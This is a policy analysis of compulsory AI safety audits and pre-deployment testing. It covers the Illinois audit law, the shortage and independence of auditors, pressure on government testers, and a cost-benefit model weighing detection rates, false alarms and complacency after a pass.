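Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but trade groups say there is nobody to do them. NetChoice (2026) told legislators that companies would face penalties of up to $3 million for not having audits, even though there are no recognised standards or certified auditors for them. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) asked the governor to follow Virginia, which ordered a study of whether independent verification is feasible before requiring it.

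Both groups represent technology companies, but regulators seem to share part of the worry. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still asking experts what qualifications outside evaluators should have. The pool of experts is also small. SecureBio (2026), which designs tests for biological risks, has worked for both the American and European governments. The Carnegie Endowment paper that Ziosi co-wrote had 13 authors, one of whom has since joined Anthropic and another the California office that receives reports under SB 53.

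If lawmakers wait for auditors to appear before requiring audits, they could wait indefinitely, because few people will train for work that has no customers. The Illinois audit is also more ordinary than its critics suggest. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law and has adequate internal controls. Judging whether a model could automate AI research is much harder, and there is a shortage of auditors who can do it.

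Auditors also have to be willing to report bad news. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with auditors who measured factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the reports became much more accurate and the factories polluted less. This is good evidence for Anthropic's suggestion that the government assign evaluators at random.

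Government testers can also come under pressure. CAISI has had no permanent director since its last one resigned, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think the move might bring the centre more influence and money. Outsiders can't easily check the wider programme either, because the White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

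According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI has given £5.6 million to a research programme run by Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests OpenAI's models. The money funds alignment research rather than tests, so the conflict of interest is mild. A compulsory fee on every developer, like New York's, would be safer than a gift because no company could threaten to withdraw the money.

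### When does a test pay?

A test is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of running it and of its false alarms. In symbols, it pays if

p × s × H > C + (1 − p) × f × W.

- p is the chance that a model is dangerous.
- s is the share of dangerous models that the test catches.
- H is the harm avoided by catching one.
- C is the cost of the test and the delay.
- f is the share of safe models that the test wrongly flags.
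- W is the loss from withholding a safe model.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 1%, s is 80%, f is 10%, C is $0.05 billion and W is $5 billion. The right-hand side is then $0.545 billion, so H must exceed about $68 billion, which is equivalent to about 6,800 deaths at $10 million per death. False alarms make up about nine-tenths of the cost, so reducing them would save far more than making the test cheaper.

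| Share of dangerous models caught | 1% false alarms | 10% false alarms | 30% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $12 billion | $68 billion | $192 billion |
| 30% | $33 billion | $182 billion | $512 billion |

The table shows how large H must be for the test to break even. For someone who thinks the chance of danger, p, is 10%, H must be only about $6 billion, but it must be nearly $690 billion for someone who thinks p is 0.1%. Much of the disagreement over compulsory testing is about p, which budget estimates can't settle.

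C is also easy to underestimate. $50 million is plausible if the tests run alongside work the company would do anyway. If they delay release by a month, at a cost of $0.5 billion, the break-even harm rises from $68 billion to about $124 billion. s should count only the dangerous models that the developer would otherwise release. If a company's own tests would already catch half of all dangerous models, a compulsory test that catches 80%, including all of those, raises the share caught by only 30 percentage points.

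A pass may also make people careless. A company might reduce its monitoring, or customers might trust the model with more. Suppose this makes a dangerous model that passes do a fraction g more harm than it would have done untested. The left-hand side becomes

p × H × (s − (1 − s) × g).

If g is 50%, the stronger test can still be worth requiring, and its break-even harm rises only to about $78 billion. The weaker test, which catches 30% of dangerous models, now does more harm than good however large H is, because it passes the other 70% and makes each of them 50% more harmful. A larger H, which normally strengthens the case for testing, increases the weaker test's net harm.

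Legislators can reduce W, the cost of a false alarm, by letting a developer appeal or fix the model and retake the test. If a false alarm costs $0.5 billion instead of $5 billion, the original break-even harm falls to about $12 billion. Legislators could also require developers to publish the results without requiring approval before deployment. Suppose publication stops only half of the dangerous models the test catches, but a false alarm costs $0.05 billion. Publication then breaks even at about $14 billion of harm, and requiring approval does better only if a dangerous model would do more than about $120 billion of harm.
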